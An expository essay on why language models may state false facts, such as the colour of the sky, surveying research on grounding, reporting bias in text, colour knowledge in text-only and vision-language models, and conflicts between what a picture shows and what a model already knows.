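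Asking a model which source it trusts is an imperfect way to predict what it will do. When the researchers compared the models' stated preferences with their behaviour, the two pointed in the same direction in 139 of 195 cases and in opposite directions in 38. Wan and colleagues found a worse mismatch in the older models, whose ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little to do with whether they sided with it.

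A preference for official sources can also mislead a model. Some government websites still give Mount Bartle Frere's old height of 1,622 metres. When the blogger who investigated the mountain asked OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, for its height, o1 mentioned both figures but chose 1,622 metres as the one officially recognised by the Queensland Government. The survey that measured 1,611 metres was also official. To choose correctly, o1 would have needed to compare how and when each figure was obtained, not just who published it.

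A model may give the right answer with the wrong level of confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that unreliable evidence in the prompt helped a model answer more questions correctly, but the model's confidence didn't reflect that unreliability. In the observatory example, a model like this could answer "blue" with no less confidence if both observatories had used the same instrument.

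## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

Better text, or better use of it, could in principle correct a missing fact, a learned falsehood or a badly weighed source. But Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, however much text it has. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, traces the dispute to a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and describes confusion about what the claim was. Some of the confusion may come from the word "meaning", which Bender and Koller use in a specific sense.

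### The argument and the octopus

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. $M$ contains the matching pairs, such as "Open the window!" and a speaker's wish to have a particular window opened. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Expressions also have conventional meanings, which stay the same whoever is speaking. These also connect to something outside language, since people must be able to check a sentence's conventional meaning against the world.

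According to this argument, meaning links form to something outside language. A model that only predicts text has only form to learn from, and form alone doesn't carry enough information to recover what it is linked to. The argument concludes that the model can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit or observe the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's replies accurately and notices which words occur in similar contexts. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

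O handles small talk well because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. When an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, O can't give a useful answer. OpenAI's GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller sent it a similar plea.

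They conclude that A had been supplying the meaning all along. People who write English sentences normally mean something by them, so A assumed that O did too.

The bear test is not very decisive, because O has very little information as well as no link between the word "stick" and sticks. The islanders had probably never discussed how to fight a bear. If O had tapped every cable in the world and read thousands of survival guides, it might send A a usable plan without ever having seen a stick. GPT-2's reply is also weak evidence, because a small, early model could have failed by learning too little from its text.

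Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people constantly have new things to say and O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that can combine things it has read doesn't need a stored reply for every message. The argument was supposed to settle how far a learner can do this from form alone.

Another of their examples better separates missing information from missing grounding. Suppose developers train a model on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, then show it a photograph and ask how many dogs in it are jumping. The model has plenty of text and images, but nothing in its training has paired the word "dog" with pictures of dogs.

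Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, asks people to imagine trying to learn Thai in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time but no pictures or text in other languages. A visitor could look for a translation of a book they know well, but that works only because they use knowledge from outside the library. The example is persuasive, though partly because no visitor could analyze a whole library statistically, as a model does. It is hard to tell from imagining the visit what such an analysis would find.

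Bender and Koller also point out that children don't learn a language from television. Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes did not pick up German, even though they saw pictures along with the words. The example is therefore better evidence for the importance of interacting with other people than for the importance of seeing.

### Traces of the world in text

A common reply is that text-only training gives a model more than form. A digital photograph is only an array of numbers, but it carries information about a scene because light from the scene produced those numbers. People write "blue sky" partly because they have seen one, so text also carries information about the world.

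A camera responds to whatever is in front of it, while a writer selects, exaggerates and sometimes lies. Text is therefore a less faithful record than a photograph, but it still records things outside the text.

Bender and Koller accept that the islanders' messages depend on what the islanders mean, and call the messages a projection of the islanders' intents into linguistic form. But they think it is hopeless to reconstruct the intents from the form without a way to test guesses about them. Their example with the unpaired photographs is a good answer here. In it, they grant that both text and images carry information about dogs, and ask how a learner would discover that the two are about the same thing.

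A program might connect words to the world by matching patterns. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translated sentences. They admit that their conclusion would seem to be undermined if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, but add that one could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Still, if a program can match French words to English words by their patterns of use, another might match words to kinds of picture in a similar way, provided that the relations among words are similar enough to the relations among things.

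### Learning from statements of equality

Computer code is a simpler case. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on Java programs, without their inputs and outputs, could not learn to run them. But programmers also write tests, which state that two expressions have the same value. Because programmers expect these tests to pass, the tests are evidence of something about what the code does. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such text, but say that developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret tests, and that the tests already provide partial grounding.

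English has similar statements, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns." Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a perfect learner could get from them. They imagined that the learner could ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always receive the right answer:

$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

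Here $e$ and $e'$ are expressions, $\kappa$ is the text around them, and the double brackets stand for an expression's value. The learner can make only a finite number of queries, and uses the answers to build a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which can't make queries, must then determine from the representations whether two expressions have the same value in any given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. It requires identifying which expressions share a value, but not what the value is.

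They proved that emulation is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. In arithmetic, "2+6" always equals 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one equal to "2+6", and stores that string's position in the list. It does the same for "4+4" and stops at the same string, so the two expressions get the same number.

Emulation can be impossible if values change with context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a set of languages whose programs check whether a number $n$ is less than a secret number $M$, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks about values of $n$ up to 1,000, and the check is always true. $M$ could then be 1,001 or infinity. At $n = 1{,}001$ the check is false in the first case and true in the second, but the learner has built the same representation in both cases because it received the same answers.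 However many questions the learner asks, the same problem arises at a larger $n$.

The proof requires the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. If someone sets a largest $n$ in advance, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. Merrill and colleagues also assume that a value depends only on the surrounding text, not on the state of the world. They say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result is likely to hold for them.

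It is also unclear whether the obstacle is a lack of grounding. Running one of these programs for a particular $n$ shows whether the check is true, but the learner can already find that out by asking. A learner that could run only finitely many programs would therefore be stuck in the same place. Being told $M$ would solve the problem, but a line of text could do that. The proof seems to be mainly about generalising from limited evidence to an unlimited number of cases, and the colour of the sky at noon isn't a problem of that kind.

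### A map of the colours

A learner that knows only how words relate to one another might still build an accurate map without knowing what it is a map of. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, text-only models widely used at the time, had such a map for colour.

The researchers used a study in which 51 people named 330 colour samples to give each of the 18 most common colour words a position in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then placed each word in hundreds of simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged each model's activations. Finally, they checked whether the words with the most similar activations were also the words for the colours that look most alike.

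Kendall's $\tau$, which measures agreement between the two orderings, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. BERT reached 0.24 at its best layer, which means its ordering agreed with the perceptual one in about 62 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance. The smallest version of BERT reached only 0.08. For violet, the model had roughly the right neighbours, including purple, lavender and pink, but the order among close neighbours was unreliable.

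In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a sample's CIELAB coordinates from these activations. It explained about 76 percentage points more of the variation than when they shuffled the colours, but simple counts of neighbouring words scored 70 to 72 on the same test. Each sample's representation blended the vectors for the words people had used for it, so their naming may have supplied much of the information.

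In both tests, warm colours matched better than cool ones, and in the second test the samples that people called blue or green matched worst. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", also matched less well. Words that appeared more often in plain statements such as "the banana is yellow" matched no better, though such statements might be expected to help most because they resemble the programmers' tests. A preliminary check of models trained on images as well as text found no major difference.

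These results show that text contains some of the structure of perceived colour, and that early models learned part of it. Bender and Koller could accept this. They describe similarity between words as "only a weak reflection of actual meaning", because a learner cannot work out from it which colour is which.

### Showing a model where north is

If a learner knows well enough how words relate to one another, connecting a few of them to the world should allow it to work out the rest. For example, someone lost in a forest who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether text-only models can do the same.

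In one experiment, a grid of zeros with a single 1 represented a small world. The prompt contained grids labelled with some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to label grids that showed south, west or southwest. The smaller models, versions of GPT-2, did no better than guessing. GPT-3 was right 30 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for picking one of the eight directions at random. The right word was among its top three answers 60 percent of the time.

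GPT-3 could have memorised similar grids from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds, so that if "north" meant east, "south" meant west. GPT-3 did almost as well, at 29 percent. When they assigned the direction words at random, which destroyed the relations between them, its accuracy fell to 8 percent. GPT-3 must therefore have used the relations between the words, not just their usual positions on a grid.

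The colour test used 367 names paired with RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows. Each prompt contained six basic colours and 57 others from one region, such as shades of red. The model then had to name colours from other regions, such as navy blue. GPT-3 was right 23 percent of the time with the true codes, 21 percent with rotated ones and 11 percent with random ones, according to the paper's table of results. (The paper's text gives a figure of over 40 percent, which doesn't match the table.) GPT-3's wrong answers were sometimes close, such as "wine" for dark red.

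The colour result is weaker evidence than the direction result. An answer counted as correct if it formed part of the right name, so "blue" was enough for "navy blue", and blue was always among the examples. GPT-3 could have scored some points by picking the basic colour with the nearest code. Nearness can't explain the direction result, because south is as far from north as a direction can be. Patel and Pavlick report lower scores but the same trends when they required the exact colour name.

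An RGB code is also text, and a model that labels it correctly still hasn't seen a colour. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that much of what people perceive would be hard to put into a prompt. The experiment doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, who allow that a model might learn meaning from form together with grounding data, but it does affect how much their conclusion matters. If a text-only model already has most of the structure, a few examples may be enough to connect its words to the world.

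### People who have never seen colours

People blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. The National Eye Institute (2021), a US government research agency, describes an intuition among philosophers, dating back to John Locke, that a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow and tomatoes are red but would have no deeper understanding of colour.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found otherwise in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Their blind participants understood why two bananas are likely to be the same colour but two cars may well not be. According to *Consensus Paper* (2023), many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to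 be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. They describe the model as trained only on text. Having many colours serves a purpose for half of the 60 objects, such as a fairy tale book, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual.

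Individual blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a reference group of sighted people, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of either the blind or the sighted group. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful.

Hauptman and colleagues also compared how many more colours each group gave to one object than to another of the same shape, such as the two books. GPT-4's differences correlated significantly with those of blind people (0.6), but not with those of sighted people (0.23). The number of pairs was small, but this pattern would be expected if sighted people partly rely on remembered objects while blind people and GPT-4 rely on what they have learned from language.

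When asked to explain their answers, blind participants tended to reason from an object's purpose. One said a manual would need a single colour to be easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 explained its answer about the manual by describing "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Because a model can describe experiences it never had, its explanations can't show whether it has grounding.

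Blind people's knowledge differs more for animals. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. According to the summary in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), blind and sighted people both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. That paper also describes a study of fruit and vegetables in which most blind participants could name the colours accurately but gave colour less importance, and did not use it to sort the items into groups.

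Judging things differently from sighted people doesn't always mean knowing less about them. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people agree least about how similar birds are to each other. It also notes that sighted people in industrialised societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare living things, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat. Two people may therefore know much the same about crows and doves but disagree about how alike they are.

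These studies are good evidence that a person can learn a great deal about colour without seeing it, but weaker evidence about a learner with no senses at all. A blind child can feel the warmth of the sun, taste a ripe strawberry and hold the banana that a parent is calling yellow. When people tell the child about colours, they use many words that the child has already connected to things. Blind people also talk with sighted people and can ask them questions.

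A text-only model has none of this, though it was trained on far more text about colour than any person could read. Its correlation of about 0.5 with human judgments shows that text alone carries some of the same information, but not that the model connects "yellow" to anything in the world.

### Saying "blue" without grounding

Even if Bender and Koller are right that no text-only model connects "sky" to the sky or "blue" to any colour, such a model could still answer "blue" every time when asked the sky's colour. The octopus would too, if A and B had often written about blue skies. Whether the answer is true depends on the sky and on what the English words mean, not on how the model or the octopus learned them.

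A grounded speaker can say that the sky is purple. She may be looking at a sunset, lying, or mixing up two words as she learns English. Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing communicative intent with truth about the world, because speakers can be mistaken or dishonest.

Even if the argument is sound, it therefore doesn't imply that a model will call the sky purple. That would follow only if text also failed to indicate which colour word is right. This is implausible for the sky, but it may be true of a violin, whose colour people rarely mention.

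The argument does predict failure at tasks that depend on the link between words and the world, such as picking out the paint sample that matches the sky. A text-only model can't attempt this unless someone turns the samples into text. If they use RGB codes, the model may succeed, because many web pages list the codes beside the names of the colours. Bender and Koller could reasonably say that the person who measured the samples had done the grounding.

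Neither O nor B can reliably answer a question about the sky over A's island at this moment. B can see, but is on another island. Both would have to wait for a message from A.

A language model cannot see the sky, but it has evidence for "blue" because people who could see the sky wrote much of the text it learned from. A person blind from birth who says that the sky is blue relies on the same kind of evidence. If "grounds" means a connection between the word and the colour, however, Bender and Koller's argument supports the view that the model has no better grounds for "blue" than for "purple".

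## What people leave unwritten, and what images add

People don't write down everything they see, so text can give the wrong idea of how common things are. Suppose a valley has 900 white sheep and 100 black ones. Local writers mention a white sheep's colour one time in 100, because readers assume it, and a black sheep's colour half the time. If they write about each sheep once, their text will contain "white sheep" 9 times and "black sheep" 50 times. A model that matched these counts would give black a probability of 85 percent, although nine in ten of the sheep are white.

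Every sentence in this example is true, so removing false text wouldn't help. The distortion comes from reporting bias, which a simple formula describes:

$$P_{\text{text}}(c) = \frac{P_{\text{world}}(c)\, r(c)}{\sum_{c'} P_{\text{world}}(c')\, r(c')}$$

Here $P_{\text{world}}(c)$ is the share of objects that have colour $c$, and $r(c)$ is the chance that a writer mentions the colour when an object has it. If $r$ is the same for every colour, the text gives the right proportions. Otherwise, more text of the same kind won't help, because twice as many sentences would double the count for every colour and leave the proportions unchanged.

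Other kinds of sentence could help a model work out that most sheep are white. A farming manual, for example, might explain that breeders prefer white wool because it takes dye well. The model would also have to learn that "black sheep" often means a disreputable relative rather than an animal.

### Green bananas

Bananas are a real example. *The World of an Octopus* reports that the phrase "green banana" is 332 percent more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection, or more than four times as common. A model that chose between the two colors in proportion to those counts would choose green 81 percent of the time.

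To test whether models inherit this bias, the researchers first needed a record of objects' real colours. They showed online workers the names of 521 common objects and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each object appears in each of 11 basic colours. They converted each object's ratings into shares that add up to 100 percent. Lemons, for example, came out as 73 percent yellow.

Every batch included spinach, and the researchers rejected any batch in which the worker rated spinach half green or less. They also removed ten sets of ratings that disagreed with everyone else's. One worker had rated stop signs as equally red, yellow and green, probably thinking of traffic lights.

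The researchers sorted the objects into 198 with a single typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that can be any colour, such as shirts. They counted how often a colour word came directly before each object's name. In Google Books, this happened in 5.6 percent of mentions of single-colour objects, 9.7 percent of mentions of objects with a few colours and 20.3 percent of mentions of objects that can be any colour. This pattern is expected from reporting bias, since writers have most reason to mention a colour that readers can't guess. The colour most often named before an object was the right one for only 43.9 percent of single-colour objects.

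Finally, the researchers had 14 text-only models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, fill in the colour in sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". The models' rankings of the colours had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the text counts, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgments.

The researchers say that a model amplifies reporting bias if its ranking matches people's judgments less closely than the ranking from the text counts does. They report that, on average, the models amplified the bias by 5.23 percent for single-colour objects and 6.26 percent for objects with a few colours. For objects that can be any colour, the models did 0.21 percent better than the text.

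This measure counts any extra error as amplification. A model that ranked the colours at random would seem to amplify the bias strongly, even though it had copied nothing from its text. The averages also include some weak models. The best version of RoBERTa was closer to people's judgments than the text counts were in all three groups, and the best version of ALBERT was closer in two. The study is therefore good evidence that these models followed the text more closely than the world, but weak evidence that training made the bias worse.

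The researchers concluded that reporting bias inherently limits text-only training, because nobody could remove it from the enormous amount of text models need. The argument would be strong if larger models had the same problem.

### Larger models

In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on the same 521 objects with models of up to 540 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2. They gave each model prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities it assigned to the 11 colours as the next word.

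Larger versions of GPT-3 did much better. With five worked examples in the prompt, the four versions, from smallest to largest, named the right colour for 19.7, 32.3, 53.5 and 82.3 percent of the single-colour objects. Google's PaLM reached 80.8 percent. Choosing the most frequent colour in the text would have scored 43.9 percent.

The two smallest versions of GPT-3 did worse than the text counts, so at least some of their errors came from learning too little about the text rather than from learning its bias too well. Across all objects, the correlation between GPT-3's answers and the text counts rose from 0.42 in the smallest version to 0.57 in the second largest, then fell slightly to 0.56 in the largest. The correlation with people's judgments kept rising, from 0.25 in the smallest version to 0.62 in the largest. As models grow, they seem first to learn more about which words go together,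 and the largest ones also seem to learn something about colour that these counts miss.

The prompt also affected accuracy. Without the worked examples, the largest GPT-3 got 71.2 percent of the single-colour objects right and PaLM only 53.0 percent. A few examples can't have taught PaLM the colours of the other objects, so it probably had much of this information already and needed the examples to determine what kind of answer to give.

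A model can know more about colour than counts from its training text would suggest, because the counts include only colour words that come right before the object's name. "Bananas turn yellow as they ripen" is excellent evidence of a banana's colour, but it adds nothing to the count for "yellow banana". Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may draw on longer passages like this, or may have learned how people use words such as "most". For example, writers often mention a green banana but have little reason to write that most bananas are green.

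Liu and colleagues also didn't have the models' training text and used Google Books as a substitute. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 worked out colours that nobody had written down, but it does show that a text-only model can overcome the misleading frequency of phrases like "green banana", which *The World of an Octopus* had treated as a built-in limit. The scores may be too low, because of the ten PaLM errors they discuss, they consider only one a clear mistake, calling picnic baskets red.

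### Training on pictures

A photograph of bananas shows their colour whether or not anyone would mention it. Training on images could therefore supply information that writers leave out.

*The World of an Octopus* includes an early test of this using OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP doesn't complete sentences, so the researchers trained a small network to predict an object's colours from each model's internal representation of the object's name. They trained it on up to 311 objects and tested it on others. With all 311, predictions from CLIP had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's judgments, compared with 0.55 for the best RoBERTa model and 0.54 for the best GPT-2 model. With only 13 training objects, CLIP's lead over RoBERTa was 0.03.

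CLIP's advantage fits the idea that pictures help, but CLIP was also trained on different text, because it learned from captions. Captions have omissions too. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* used theories of human communication to predict what people would leave out of captions, and confirmed that this information was scarce in public collections of captioned images. Vision-language models trained on those collections did badly at the kinds of reasoning that depended on it.

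Someone who captions a photograph of a dog, for example, is unlikely to mention that it has four legs. The picture shows the legs, but the caption doesn't connect them with the number four. The same researchers found that the instructions given to caption writers affect what they include, so better descriptions of existing pictures may help more than adding pictures with the usual captions.

CLIP is also a very different kind of program from GPT-2, so a fairer comparison would start with one text-only model, train a copy of it on images, and ask both the same questions. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 30 models, including several such pairs, on more than 1,700 questions about the senses.

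Most of the test was 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions. One asks how burgundy differs in hue from red (it is more purplish), and others ask which fruit has the roughest skin or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. The researchers wanted questions that people could answer by imagining the experience rather than remembering a fact.

Adding images made little difference. In the four pairs that Yang and colleagues compared on these questions, the vision-language model beat its text-only partner by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The average gain was 2.3 points overall, about 2.7 on visual questions and 1.4 on questions about the other senses. The best model overall, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69 percent right, while graduate students got 86 percent. The text-only Qwen-Max scored highest on the visual questions, with 61 percent, ahead of every model trained on images.

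These results are less informative about the sky's colour than about other visual knowledge, and they don't imply that a text-only model would struggle to name the colour of an ordinary object. The models did worst on spatial questions, such as which way the opening of a rotated 7 faces, and better on colour questions. The students got only 66 percent of the questions about hue, brightness and saturation right, so some of those questions may have tested vocabulary or had debatable answers.

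The rest of the test used 349 groups of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big". Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's representation of the first word was closer to its synonym than to its opposite. BERT, an early text-only model, scored highest overall, at 72 percent, while VisualBERT, a version trained on images, scored 64 percent. CLIP scored highest on the visual words, at 75 percent.

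Some of the failures don't seem to come from a lack of sensory knowledge. Most models placed "green" closer to "red" than to "verdant". Writers use "green" and "red" in many of the same sentences and seldom use "verdant" at all, so a model could make this error even if it had learned that grass is green.

Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini, a vision-language model, on some of their multiple-choice questions, using text alone. Its score on the remaining questions rose from 58 to 79 percent, a much larger gain than the text-only models in the matched pairs got from images. It answered every test question about colour attributes correctly, up from 57 percent, but still did much worse than people on the spatial questions. The training may partly have taught it the style of the questions, and the same method did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models. Still, more text could provide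 much of what GPT-4o mini lacked on colour.

### Ratings of the senses

A study of word ratings gives more support to the idea that images matter. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. For a word like "flower", the questions included how exciting it is, how much people experience it by smelling, and how much they do so through movements of the torso.

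Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that a model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons for qualities such as emotion and how easy something is to imagine, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for bodily movement.

They then asked whether the models with image training had improved most where vision matters most. They measured how closely human ratings of each quality followed human ratings for vision. The strength of that link explained about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 percent in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5's ratings of visual experience had a correlation of 0.27 with people's ratings, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.76.

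One would expect this pattern if pictures had helped. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, take it as evidence that vision adds something to language, but note that language models can reproduce some human associations with colour from text alone. They ask how much sensory experience language already contains, and this open question makes it hard to say where the contribution of text ends.

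But GPT-4 also matched individual people about as well as they matched each other on taste and on sensations inside the body, where GPT-3.5 had been far behind. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning in one sense may carry over to others, which could explain the improvement on taste even though photographs don't record it. But GPT-4 could also have improved because OpenAI gave it more or better text. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images because the companies disclose so little about how they trained these models.

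A low score on such ratings may also be easy to correct without images. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance on them. A model can also do well on ratings but badly on a less direct test. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier experiments. The models' lists drew much less on bodily and emotional experience than people's did, but the models came closer to people when asked directly about those kinds of experience.

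### A fairer comparison

Matched pairs like those of Yang and colleagues solve part of the problem, since both models begin with the same parameters. But developers who add images also add captions, instructions and sample conversations, any of which could raise or lower a score on written questions. The measured gain also depends on which text-only model serves as the comparison. Yang and colleagues paired the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, which scored 51.0 percent, with the base model Qwen2-7B, which scored 49.4, for a gain of 1.6 points. Pairing it with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the text-only assistant, would have doubled the gain to 3.2 points.

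A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one model for the same number of steps: the first on pictures with their captions, the second on the same pictures and captions in mismatched pairs, and the third on those captions alone. If only the first copy learned that violins are brown, it must have learned this from the link between the pictures and the words. If the third did just as well, the captions would have been enough.

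Such an experiment would also need questions on which text gives misleading evidence. If a model has already learned from text that bananas are yellow, a photograph of one won't teach it their colour, so a test full of familiar objects could show no benefit from images even if they teach a great deal about unfamiliar ones.

### When the picture and the memory disagree

So far, the models have answered questions in words. A vision-language model can also look at a picture while it answers, which is closer to a person looking out of the window. It should be able to report what it sees, even if that contradicts what it has learned. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five leading models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

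The researchers began with ordinary pictures of familiar things, such as animals, logos and flags, and all five models identified and counted everything correctly. They then gave dogs a fifth leg, birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Accuracy averaged 17 percent across all the altered images, 2.5 percent for the mammals and 1 percent for the birds. About 76 percent of all answers matched the familiar answer the researchers had predicted, such as the usual number of legs.

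Vo and colleagues attribute these errors largely to knowledge the models learned from text. Printing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, which supports this explanation. The background also gives clues about the subject, and removing it raised accuracy by 21 points. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning, reaching about 40 percent on some of the questions, and then fell as the reasoning grew longer still.

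But the models had also seen many photographs of four-legged dogs, so their expectations may have come from images as much as from text. And some errors had nothing to do with prior knowledge. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. For that cell, the models often gave the number that fit the pattern, although nobody had published these grids before.

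*CounterCount* (2026) raises a related objection to this kind of test. When the only change is one extra leg, or when the question involves counting many items or judging geometric shapes, it is hard to tell whether a model ignored what it saw or failed to see it. The perfect scores on ordinary pictures don't rule out poor visual perception, because a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting its legs.

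This is much less of a problem for colour, because colour covers most of the object. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three smaller models on recoloured photographs of 575 objects, in which a strawberry might be blue. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models gave the colour in the picture 82 to 84 percent of the time. They did only slightly better with ordinary photographs, and most of their errors were near misses, such as gold for orange.

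The models also tended to follow the picture when asked about an object's usual colour. When they were shown a blue strawberry and asked "What color are most strawberries?", the correct answer was still red, but their accuracy on such questions was only 38 to 47 percent, compared with 84 to 87 percent when the photograph showed the normal colour. A model that would otherwise say the sky is usually blue might therefore answer "purple" if the user uploads a photograph of a purple sunset.

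This would be a prompt-induced error, because the model would still have the right information. Golovanevsky and colleagues saw this by converting the activations at each layer into a provisional answer. In one model, LLaVA-Next, the usual colour often gained probability in the middle and later layers, but the colour in the picture became more probable near the final layer.

They could also change which colour won. They recorded the model's activations for both questions about each recoloured picture and averaged the difference:

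$$S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_i^{\text{this}} - h_i^{\text{most}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of pictures, and $h_i^{\text{this}}$ and $h_i^{\text{most}}$ are the activations at one layer for the "this" and "most" questions about picture $i$. Adding $S$ to the activations pushed the model toward the colour in the picture, and on average it moved 92.5 percent of colour answers from the usual colour to that one. Subtracting $S$ pushed the model toward the usual colour. The models didn't have to learn a new fact about strawberries, so both answers must have been available to them.

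It isn't clear why the models relied on memory in one study and on the picture in the other. An extra leg is easier to miss than a change of colour, but the two studies also used different models. Together, the studies show that a model given a picture can make an absurd error either by missing what is unusual about the object shown or by treating one unusual object as typical.

### Shown but not named

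Even when a picture contains nothing unusual, a model may fail to use what it knows about the object shown. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) tested seven vision-language models on questions about things such as foods, animals and landmarks. In one version, the question named the object, such as Stonehenge, and the image contained no useful information. In the other, the model saw a photograph of Stonehenge and the question didn't name it.

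A model could fail the second version because it didn't recognise Stonehenge or didn't know the fact. To rule out both explanations, the researchers kept a question only if the model could identify the object in the photograph and answer correctly when given both the photograph and the name. They also removed questions that a model could answer without knowing what the object was.

On the remaining questions, the models were right 84.7 percent of the time when they read the name, but only 42.1 percent when they had to use the photograph. The gap was widest for simple sums with handwritten digits. The models scored almost 99 percent on questions such as "5 + 17", but 31 percent when a picture replaced the 5. They could recognise the digit and add, but often failed when a question required both steps.

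The selection of questions may exaggerate the gap a little. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer when it read the object's name, which favors the version that includes it. But this advantage seems too small to explain why accuracy fell by half. The models were also older ones, such as LLaVA and GPT-4V.

The result may also explain why image training did so little for the models that Yang and colleagues tested. If a model can't easily use facts it learned from text when it sees a picture, it may also have trouble using what it learned from pictures when it reads a question. A vision-language model could then have seen a million pictures of blue skies and still depend mainly on what people wrote about them. This is a guess, because Ashok and colleagues tested only for the first problem.

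They also told the models to answer directly. A model that first wrote "this is Stonehenge" would have the name in its own text when it answered, and might do nearly as well as if the user had typed the name.

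## How to find the cause of a given error

Any of the five causes can make a model say the sky is purple, so finding the one responsible takes further tests. The table lists five, roughly in order of the resources they require, starting with the least. Anyone who can query a model can rephrase a question or try the claim in other tasks. Searching the training text requires an open corpus, and changing that text requires the means to train a model.

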